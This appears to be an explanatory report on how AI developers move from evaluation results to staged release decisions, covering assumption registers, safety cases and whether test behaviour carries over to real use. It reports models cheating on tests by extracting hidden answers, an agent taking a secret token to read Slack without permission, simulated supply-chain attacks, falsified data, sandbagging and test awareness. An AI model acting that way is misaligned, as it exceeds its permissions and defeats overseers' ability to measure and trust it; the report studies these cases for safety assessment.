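# From AI evaluation results to release decisions: the assumptions that set the pace of deployment

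## What a test result says and what a release decision needs

Companies that build general-purpose AI systems, which can write text, answer questions and operate computers, test them before public release. In such a test, called an *evaluation*, people run the system under set conditions to learn what it can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. The results inform a decision about *deployment pacing*, meaning how fast to expand access from a few users to many and whether to pause along the way. Results alone cannot settle that decision, because a test covers only the conversations the testers thought to include. After release, people the testers have never met use the system over months, and the consequences depend on more than the software.

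In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute thought the science of AI evaluation was too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe. It also said it could not turn test results into risk assessments without "risk modelling", a detailed account of how a given ability leads to actual damage.

### What tests measure

Most testing so far has measured *capability*, the most a system can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes how its members test for capabilities that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. They may compare a new model with an older one that they have already judged safe. They may look for a particular skill whose absence has so far held attackers back, such as the laboratory technique a novice would need to make a biological weapon.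 Or they may have novices work through a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. The simulation gives the most direct evidence but takes the longest. The AI Security Institute estimated that automated tests take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and that the most thorough work with experts and human subjects takes several weeks, which is hard to fit in when a launch date is near.

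A system may be able to do something but rarely do it. A system's *propensity* is what it tends to do, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) shows how researchers can measure this separately from capability. One of its test items offers a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, and $500 with a probability of 1%. A capable model can work out that the expected values are $10, $15 and $5, but its choice depends on how much risk it tends to take. The researchers built tests for four such tendencies, including giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Systems with similar capabilities performed differently on tasks, in predictable ways, because their tendencies differed.

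The difference between what a model can do and what it tends to do matters a great deal for a release decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing a system can complete a task is little evidence of when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed. If a model has once written working attack code, it has that ability, whatever the results of later tests. But a tendency is a rate measured on a particular mix of requests, so it may change if the mix changes.

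Other tests concern *safeguards*, measures that make harm in use less likely or less severe. Some are built into the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Others are applied around it, including classifiers (smaller programs that screen inputs and outputs), limits on access, and account monitoring. Testers attack these measures and record what gets through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, found that such attacks had become harder, but that users could still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. A good score on a safeguard test therefore means that a particular group of testers mostly failed to get past the safeguards in the time they had.

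It also matters whether the testers evaluated a model or a system. A *model* is the trained program, and a *system* is the model together with everything a developer has built around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Another company can build a customer-service agent on the same model with other tools and filters. That agent is a different system with different risks, so a result for the model alone is weak evidence about it. The difference can affect measured safety, which *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found could vary by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the format of the test.

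### The release stages

Developers rarely release a system to everyone at once. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on what they disclose, found seven that describe the stages of a release. Google, for instance, describes a process that may start with internal testing, move to trusted external testers, and then extend to a small portion of users. Names and boundaries vary between companies, but the following sequence fits most of them. A *release stage* is a defined level of access, and a *gate* is the set of conditions a system must meet before it moves to the next stage.

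| Release stage | Who can use the system | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Employees, for testing or for their daily work | Watch all use and stop it at once |
| Selected testers | Outside specialists and partner firms, by agreement | Watch use closely and end any tester's access |
| Limited preview | A capped group of customers, or the users of one product or country | Monitor, limit numbers, withdraw the system |
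| General availability | Anyone who signs up, through an app or an API (a channel for requests from other software) | Monitor by automated means; withdraw the system, at a cost to everyone who relies on it |
| Published weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Offer a corrected version, which users may ignore |

Staff use is already a form of deployment, and companies have begun to treat it as one. A company can hold a system back at any stage, including this first one. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the company had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

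The last rung, releasing a model's weights, differs from the rest because the developer cannot recall them. *Weights* are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. On earlier rungs, the developer keeps the option of *rollback*, which means withdrawing the system or returning users to an earlier version. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call an open release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The developer also can no longer see how people use the model, and users can remove its safeguards by further training. Tse and colleagues, who wrote for the research group Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, still see large benefits in open weights for research, competition and privacy. They conclude that the tests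 before an open release should trigger caution at a lower level of capability, because little can be corrected afterwards.

### GPT-2 and the two meanings of "staged release"

The idea of releasing a language model in steps goes back to GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (weights) that OpenAI announced in February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, abuse and spam, so it at first published only a small version with 124 million parameters. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. OpenAI defined this "staged release" as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". The pauses were meant to give people time to study each version and its effects.

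Meanwhile, outside partners studied the larger models under agreement with OpenAI, and their findings informed its release decisions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of texts from three sizes of model. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. OpenAI cited the small last increase as a reason to release the full model. But its own program for detecting GPT-2's text was right only about 95% of the time, and OpenAI had written in August that a detector in real use would probably need 99.9% or better. By then it had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, so it no longer had sole control of the technology.

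In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, but acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. This limit mattered because at every stage of the GPT-2 release OpenAI published weights, which people ran on their own computers where OpenAI could not watch them. Finding no strong evidence in nine months was therefore some evidence that misuse was rare, but it also reflected how little OpenAI could see.

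The phrase has since changed meaning. Developers now mostly keep the weights and widen access to a single model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it planned to share it at first with only a small group of partners, at the US government's request (McNeal, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, 2026). In September, Google similarly withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

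The two practices require developers to guess at different things. In 2019 anyone could download each version, and OpenAI had to guess from a weaker model how a stronger one would fare. Today the model stays roughly the same from stage to stage, and the developer has to guess from a few users, often hand-picked, how millions of others will behave. One clear advantage of the newer practice is that the developer can monitor what happens and reverse the rollout.

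### A formula for expected harm

To see what that guess involves, it helps to break harm into parts:

*expected harm per week = exposure × prevalence × share not stopped by safeguards × average severity*

*Exposure* is the number of conversations (or, for an agent, actions) that a release leads to in a week. *Prevalence* is the share of them in which the model produces a given kind of harmful output. The third factor is the fraction of those outputs that get past the filters and other safeguards. *Severity* is the damage done by each output that gets through, in money, injuries or another suitable unit.

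A system that handles a million conversations a week and produces a harmful output in one of every 100,000 produces ten harmful outputs a week. If its filters miss one in five, two get through. If each of those costs somebody $500, the expected harm is $1,000 a week.

The formula is exact only if each average covers the right cases. Severity has to be averaged over the outputs that the safeguards fail to stop. Suppose nine of the ten harmful outputs would cost $10 each and the tenth $10,000. The average over all ten is $1,009, which implies that two that get through would cost about $2,018. But if the $10,000 output goes to a skilled attacker who always beats the filters, then that output and a $10 one get through every week, and the harm is $10,010, about five times as much. A team that multiplies overall averages will underestimate the harm whenever the users who would do the most damage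 are also the best at evasion.

Tests provide much more evidence about some of these factors than others. A tendency test estimates prevalence only for the conversations in the test, so applying the result to deployment assumes that real users will bring a similar mix. A safeguard test estimates the third factor for the attacks that the testers tried. A team can easily count the same protection twice. If the testers ran the complete system with its filters on, their count of harmful outputs already reflects the filters, and multiplying it by the share not stopped would count the filters' effect again.

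Tests do not measure exposure. The developer has to assume a figure, forecast from earlier products, or, in the early stages, choose one by capping the number of users. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can limit or measure exposure. Severity is the factor that depends most on conditions outside the laboratory. Capability tests provide some evidence about it, since a model that cannot help with a serious attack cannot make one worse, but the damage also depends on who receives the output, what they do with it and how well the people around them can respond. Tse and colleagues point out more generally that a change in the deployment environment can alter a model's risk considerably even if its capabilities stay the same.

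Even if all four factors are right, the result is an average, which can hide the risk of a rare disaster. Imagine one system that causes 1,000 small harms a week at $100 each, and another that causes no harm except for a one in 100,000 chance each week of a $10 billion catastrophe. Expected harm is $100,000 a week for both. The first developer will see the damage within days and can compensate the victims. The second has a better than 99.9% chance of seeing no harm in the first year, so a clean record would not show that the danger was small. For harms of this kind, a release decision needs a separate judgement about the worst case, which is partly why company frameworks set thresholds for particular dangerous capabilities.

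### An invented release

Suppose a company builds a chat assistant. Its testers hold 10,000 conversations with it and find no harmful output. They run the model with its outside filters switched off, so the result is evidence only about prevalence. The company plans a first stage with 1,000 weekly users, a limited preview with 100,000, and general availability with 100 million. It expects each user to hold ten conversations a week.

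Users will then have 10,000 conversations a week at the first stage, a million at the second and a billion at the third. The first week of the first stage will include as many conversations as the entire test. At general availability, users will have that many about every six seconds.

The company has a plan for exposure and a count of zero for prevalence. Statistics can put an upper limit on the true rate, which may not be zero. The company doesn't yet have figures for what the filters miss or for severity. It would rely on the same zero count at all three stages, but the third stage has 100,000 times as many conversations as the first, so any error in the estimated rate would change the expected number of failures by 100,000 times as much.

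## Writing down the assumptions before deciding

The company in the example found zero harmful outputs and plans a release in three stages. Getting from that result to the plan takes several steps of reasoning, which people easily skip in a meeting because each seems obvious to whoever takes it. An *assumption register* is a written list of what a release decision takes for granted, with the evidence for each item and what would overturn it. Writing the assumptions down lets people dispute them, test them and return to them a month later, which they can't do with a shared feeling that the tests went well.

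### Building the register

The first line states the decision, including the version, the safeguards, the stage and the period, as in "Open version 1.0, with its filters on, to 1,000 weekly users for four weeks." "Release the assistant" is too vague because it could mean a thousand users or a hundred million. The entries below the first line apply only to the decision stated there.

The team then starts from the test result and writes down what each step requires. To conclude from the zero count that the model rarely produces harmful outputs, the team has to assume that the testers would have recognised one. To extend that conclusion to 1,000 users, it has to assume that the users will make requests similar to the testers' and that the model will respond to them in the same way. The second assumption may not hold, because some models can detect when they are being tested. To estimate actual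 harm, the team also has to make assumptions about which harmful outputs the filters miss and how much damage follows.

Finally, to call that harm acceptable, the team needs a limit and a reason for choosing it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a safety argument whose main claim includes a target of 1 in 10,000. One of the open objections it lists is that nobody derived this number.

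For each step, the team records the assumption, the evidence for it, their confidence in it, and what would overturn it. The team also names an owner responsible for watching for trouble and sets a date or event at which the entry expires.

Most of the work of recording an assumption is stating what would overturn it. Safety engineers call anything that weakens or invalidates a safety claim a *defeater*. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) noticed that several defeaters in the literature amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", so in *Defeater Cards* they propose a standard form for recording them. Their worked example is a drone that should detect nearby aircraft. The card records that the drone's sensors can disagree in mixed visibility, such as glare near the horizon, that this happened on 15 of 100 test missions, and that the proposed remedy does not fit every airframe. Someone outside the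 project could check these statements and would know which visibility conditions put the safety claim in doubt.

Two entries for the invented release might look like this:

| | Requests | Filters |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | The test conversations are representative of real use. | The filters are a strong second line of defence. |
| Testable wording | Sensitive requests (medicines, self-harm, weapons) made up 5% of test conversations and will make up at most 5% of users' conversations. | The filters stop at least 80% of harmful outputs. |
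| Evidence so far | The testers' own judgement; no records of real use | None |
| Confidence | Low | None yet |
| What would overturn it | More than 70 sensitive conversations in a random 1,000 from the first week | More than 40 of 200 known harmful outputs get through |
| Owner | Head of testing | Head of safeguards |
| Expires | After four weeks, or when the company admits more users | When the company changes the model or the filters |

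Nobody could show the vague wordings to be wrong, but the testable ones are useful even before the release. Suppose the assistant produces harmful outputs only when users raise sensitive subjects. If such requests make up 20% of real conversations, the rate of harmful outputs in use will be four times the rate in the test, even though the model hasn't changed. The filter entry includes a test that the company can run before anyone outside has access.

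### An assumption inside a score

Some assumptions enter an evaluation result before the release team sees it. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, encountered one when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR gives models software tasks and estimates a *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

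The estimated time horizon depends on how one counts attempts that involve cheating. METR normally counts them as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gives about 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

Each rule has some merit. A model that cheated did not do the task, but it might have been able to, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success treats finding a loophole as equal to doing the work. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, although it sounds neutral.

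The choice could determine a team's release decision. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* put 11.3 hours roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. A team comparing a new model with existing ones would see nothing unusual in 11.3 hours, but would see a very large jump at 270 hours.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That approach is reasonable, but it adds to the register the assumption that cheating did not distort OpenAI's scores as well.

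The same choice had hardly mattered seven months earlier. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it found 14 real cases of cheating in 385 runs. Counting them as successes raised the horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes, too little to affect the conclusion. The same assumption decided the result for a later model, which is a good reason to give entries an expiry date.

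A number can also depend on much smaller, unstated choices. When METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, it found that the company's summary of a survey on use of its model counted one missing answer as a "no". The reviewers agreed that the risk in question was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report.

### Barnett and Thiergart's list

A team can start from *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), which lists the main assumptions needed to argue from test results that a model is safe. Barnett and Thiergart, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were concerned with catastrophic harm, either from people misusing a model or from a model acting on its own against its developers' intentions.

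Three assumptions concern models that already exist. Complete threat modelling means that the evaluators have considered every route by which the model could do serious harm. Testers cannot let a model carry out a real attack, so they use a substitute, called a proxy task. The proxy is valid only if a model that fails it is also unable to carry out the real attack, and one unforeseen shortcut is enough to make that false. Adequate *elicitation* means that the evaluators have tried hard enough to bring out the most the model can do.

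The third assumption has failed badly in practice. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can establish the least a model can do, but not the most.

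For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think that developers could in principle justify all three, since evaluators only have to outdo the attackers. A company can give its evaluators an advantage by letting them use and further train a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. This advantage disappears once the company publishes the weights. In their companion paper, Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluations at the time did not meet the standard even for misuse.

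When a model acts on its own, evaluators have no human opponent to outdo. The model might find routes to harm that people overlook, or succeed by methods that require no skill at the substitute task. This makes complete threat modelling much harder to justify, and Barnett and Thiergart do not see how anyone could currently justify the other two assumptions.

Developers also use tests to judge whether the next model will be safe to build. They look for *precursors*, milder abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop or add protections when they find them. This takes seven more assumptions:

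| Assumption about future models | Can developers justify it? |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have foreseen all the routes to harm open to the next models | Perhaps in time for misuse; not for autonomous systems |
| The substitute tasks measure the precursors well | Same difficulties as for existing models |
| A model must have the precursors before it can have the dangerous ability | Not rigorously at present |
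| Evaluators bring out the precursors fully | Same difficulties as for existing models |
| The gap in computing power between precursor and danger is wide enough to test in | No; nobody can predict the gap or be sure it exists |
| Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable | Possibly, if developers must report it honestly |
| Forecasts of capability are accurate | Only with a track record, which did not exist in 2024 |

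The last row has begun to change. In November 2025 METR projected that the time horizon of OpenAI's models would reach about 13 hours by April 2026 in the worst case, and took 20 hours as its upper limit for the following six months. GPT-5.6 Sol came out shortly after that period. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours under the scoring rule used in the forecast, which is within the limit, but far above the limit under either of the other rules. This is limited evidence of how reliable such forecasts are, because it is a single forecast checked against a measurement that its own makers do not trust.

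### Safety cases and audit cards

Engineers have an older way of arranging this material, the *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers are expected to maintain a safety case from the start of a system's development until its retirement. The document starts with the conclusion and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Reviewers record their doubts about a claim as "defeaters". An assumption in a register usually links two levels of such an argument.

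Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Google DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation to do so. It then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) thought the safety case was unusually explicit, but could not tell what decision it supported, or whether Google DeepMind had used it for a decision at all. It covered "internal deployment", which might have meant one laboratory or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also did not specify what would make it invalid, although the company was working to improve some of the abilities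 whose absence the argument relied on.

The reviewers also challenged the assumption in the first branch that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. These accidents show that a single accepted change can cause severe harm, but not that a scheming model could get such a change past its supervisors.

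The review also offers a useful way to record confidence. Barrett and colleagues considered scoring the strength of each piece of evidence, but found that numbers would be too subjective and used verbal grades instead. They graded the narrow claim and the broad one separately. The tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tested tasks, and only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use. A register should also grade the two claims separately, because release decisions nearly always rest on the broad one.

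Audit cards describe a particular test, whereas safety cases are organised around a conclusion. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report give its justifications, assumptions and limitations. The report should also describe the evaluators, what they tested and how, their access and resources, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. A completed card would supply much of the information for a register's evidence column.

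Few reports would supply enough information to write down the assumptions. Staufer and colleagues read 20 reports on leading models from 2023 to early 2025. Eighteen discussed limitations, but only 12 mentioned assumptions, and none stated when its results would go out of date, for example after further training or a change in how people use the system. The researchers scored what the reports disclosed, not how good the tests were.

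### Stopping, or going on in smaller steps

People who agree that assumptions should be written down still disagree about what to do when one has little support. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish their lists and outside experts to review them. They say regulation should halt development and certain deployments if the justifications are inadequate, and that for high-risk systems the assumptions should hold "with very high probability". They also believe that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions about autonomous systems, so their rule, taken literally, would stop work on any model capable enough for its autonomy to be a serious danger.

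The alternative is to proceed with limits and margins, as METR did in its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A table in its report paired five key assumptions with assurances from OpenAI, including one that the company had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically. METR stated that it had not independently verified these assurances. It allowed for error by projecting progress pessimistically, rounding the result up, and comparing it with a level of danger that it placed higher still. Its conclusion applied for six months and assumed no sudden break in the trend.

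*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) suggests a graded response for AI systems that make judgements about people, as in hiring. The institution must reformulate or withdraw a claim that has no clear meaning. If the evidence is too weak, it must gather more, narrow the use or hold the system back. If the evidence supports only a limited use, it may allow that use alone and must monitor it. If the evidence contradicts the claim, it must suspend the use and reconsider past decisions. Under this scheme, an unjustified assumption usually leads to a smaller release and only sometimes to no release.

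Which side is right depends partly on how much the safety case relies on the assumption. Barrett and colleagues hold that nobody can accept the remaining risk while a safety case has unresolved defeaters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* treats the open defeaters in its own example as less serious, because the argument there also relies on supervision and other safeguards. Many of the same objections would defeat an argument based only on what the model cannot do.

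It also depends on whether the developer would notice a failure in time. If the invented company is wrong about its users' requests, it will find out within a week from a preview with 1,000 people, and it can close the preview. A small step is an easy way to test that assumption, and halting until someone has justified it in theory would achieve little. But the company would learn much less from a small step if the model hid its behaviour. After evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, and warned that it might worry more about later models that misbehaved less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Release stages also don't help against harm that begins inside the company, during training or staff use. Barnett and Thiergart's demand for justification in advance seems the sounder rule for dangers that a developer could not see or reverse,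 even though it is burdensome.

### Assumptions nobody thought of

A register may omit assumptions because its writers didn't notice them or because they chose to leave them out. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many trivial objections and leaves out the serious ones so that its argument looks well tested. Mukundan and colleagues add that a completed template gives no assurance by itself.

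Outside reviewers can find some of what a safety case leaves out. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers work out how the system could cause harm before they read the developer's account, first alone and then as a group, so that neither the developer nor the most outspoken reviewer decides what the group considers. Their own team also wrote "counter-cases", full arguments that the system was not safe enough to deploy, and looked through past disasters for events that the safety case implied could not happen. This took six people about a day a week for three months, or four person-months. Few launch schedules leave time for that, so a company that wants such a review has to start it well before the final tests.

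Barnett and Thiergart doubt that people, even good reviewers, can foresee everything a very different kind of mind might do. They suggest that a language model that has also learned from genetic data might spot a biological threat that no human expert has considered. Drafting the assumptions carefully does not remove this problem.

A company can decide in advance how it will respond to surprises. The invented company could review a random sample of all conversations as well as those its filters flag, since the filters search only for harms that somebody has already imagined. It could also end the register with a rule that if a serious harm occurs that no entry covered, access stays at its present level until the team has written the missing entry and checked which other entries relied on it.

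## Whether behaviour in tests carries over to real use

The invented company's register contains two assumptions about real use: that users will make requests like the testers', and that the model will respond to them as it did in testing. Neither is likely to hold exactly. A team that lists how its test differed from the finished product can often tell whether the result is too pessimistic or too optimistic, and sometimes by roughly how much.

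### How tests differ from use

Testers often choose difficult requests on purpose, so a model can fail far more often in tests than in ordinary use. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the model's September 2026 safety report, OpenAI scored Astra on conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warned that the error rates did not represent average use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI models' scores on difficult prompts of this kind with the same models' behaviour in ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 produced hateful content for 15.9% of the difficult prompts on that subject, but in only 38 of every 100,000 replies to ordinary users, a rate about 400 times lower.

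Tests with difficult prompts can also underestimate how often a model behaves unsafely in real use. GPT-5.4 had an unsafe rate of 0.0% on the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, but in real use it helped with such requests in about 11 of every 100,000 replies.

Tools and permissions matter as much as the requests. A model that can only write text cannot misuse a password, so a test without tools will make an agent that has them look safer than it is. When OpenAI tried Astra on tasks from its own staff, one user had asked for an investigation of duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, although nothing in the conversation showed that it had permission.

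A test can also give a model more freedom than it would have in use. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of a simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists conditions that made this easier: the models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration mistake let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. But AISI thought that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. The test therefore probably overstates the danger to a company with an alert security team, and may understate what a skilled attacker could do with the same model.

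Many tests score a single reply, but people talk to a chat assistant for an hour or leave a coding agent running overnight. If a model fails in one reply in 1,000, and each reply is independent, about 2% of 20-reply conversations will contain a failure, so a count of single replies understates how many conversations go wrong. The true figure may be higher still, because once a model has gone along with a user's delusion, that exchange is part of the input for its next reply. OpenAI therefore tests conversations about mental health with simulated users who react to the model, and checks every reply instead of only the last.

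A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's first message. OpenAI tested for deception without the instructions that its own products include to discourage it, so the results are probably too pessimistic for ChatGPT users. It measured the effect of system prompt instructions in another test, which gave models office tasks with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions. Without a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases. With the policy, the rate fell to 8.0%. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Applying Sol's proportional improvement to Astra would have predicted a rate of about 1.4%, about half the measured one. Corrections for the system prompt therefore have to be measured separately for each model. They also don't hold for customers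 who build their own products on a model and write their own instructions.

A test result is hard to compare with the public product when the testers have switched off the product's safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes one such test, which AISI ran before Astra's release. AISI gave models a simulated security exercise and watched whether they attacked software outside the exercise's scope. Astra completed a *supply-chain attack*, planting malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The attacks touched no live systems, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that should block such activity in the public product.

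The 29.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often a customer's agent will attack somebody. After another test, in July, AISI explained that it disables developers' filters to see what a model can do without them, and that the conditions of that test differed from those of public use. For a release team, the 29.2% is evidence of how much depends on the filters, since the model's own restraint may not be enough if they fail.

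Two other features of the simulation probably raised the rate. Astra often asked for permission, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor might have refused, although an agent working overnight may have nobody available to ask. The wording of the task also mattered. OpenAI's system card gives an earlier set of AISI's figures, separate from the 29.2%. In those runs, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. That clarification reduced the rate about thirtyfold, but customers may not include it.

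Too little effort at elicitation makes a capability result too low, while working hard to provoke bad behaviour makes the measured rate higher than it would be in ordinary use. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing power changed both the measured ability of AI agents and how fast the best models appeared to improve. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model which narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might still learn the missing parts from material in the conversation. In a test of tendency, OpenAI had agents find a message board full of improper instructions, and repeatedly revised the test until it produced the behaviour OpenAI was looking for. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples and Astra in none. The result is useful for comparing the models, but it is very weak evidence of how often Sol would follow such instructions at work.

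### When the model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it by giving GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asking whether each came from ordinary use or a test. It classified 98.9–100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, but also misclassified 5.38% of real conversations as tests. The main clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file with a typical exercise name. In many of the misclassified conversations, users were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

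A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In ordinary use, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 0.12% of cases. In the traditional tests, it did so in 0.84% to 76.0% of cases, with the highest rate in tests designed to reveal scheming. The true rates could be higher, because the model may be aware of a test without writing about it.

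Awareness of being tested most plausibly makes results too optimistic, because a model that expects a grader may behave better than usual. It may also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous skills, which evaluators call sandbagging. Results could also be too pessimistic, because a model may behave recklessly if it believes the stakes aren't real. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in them. If it attacks only when it correctly judges its surroundings to be fake, the test is weak evidence about real attacks. However, AISI pointed to earlier security incidents in which other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their task, so relying on a model to tell the difference would be a poor safeguard.

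When a model recognises that it is being tested, even a large improvement can be hard to interpret. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests at a high reasoning setting, Astra wrote in 41.1% of samples that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. Apollo also had only three days for testing, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

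OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

The invented company can compare its own test with the planned preview in the same way. Suppose the details are as follows:

| | In the test | In the preview | The zero count is probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Testers chose them; 5% sensitive | Users choose them; share unknown | Too optimistic if users raise sensitive subjects more often |
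| Tools | None | Web search | Too optimistic |
| Length | Four replies on average | Sometimes 50 or more | Too optimistic |
| System prompt | None | Instructions to be careful | Too pessimistic |
| Outside filters | Off | On | Too pessimistic |
| Effort to provoke failures | Slight | Strong from a few users | Too optimistic |
| Signs of a test | Many | Few | Uncertain, more likely too optimistic |

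The test was harsher than the preview in two respects, which is mildly reassuring. But the test count was zero and could not have been lower, so most of the possible errors would lead the company to underestimate the risk. The table doesn't show how large the errors are. To find out, the company would have to test the model under conditions much closer to real use.

### Replaying real conversations

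*Deployment simulation* means estimating prevalence before release by having the new model answer real conversations taken from an earlier model's use. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the model now in use, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
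3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Add any important finds to the list of known misbehaviours, fix a procedure for detecting each kind, and count. The share of replies that contain it is the forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, apply the same procedure to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The requests are then as varied as those of real users, and the model has few signs that it is being tested. The method covers only one new reply per conversation, so it leaves out how the user would have reacted. The researchers accepted this because simulating several turns had not noticeably improved their estimates in early trials.

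The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. An automated grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content that OpenAI does not allow, such as harassment, and nine concerned conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The forecasts apply to only part of ChatGPT's use, because the sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve models.

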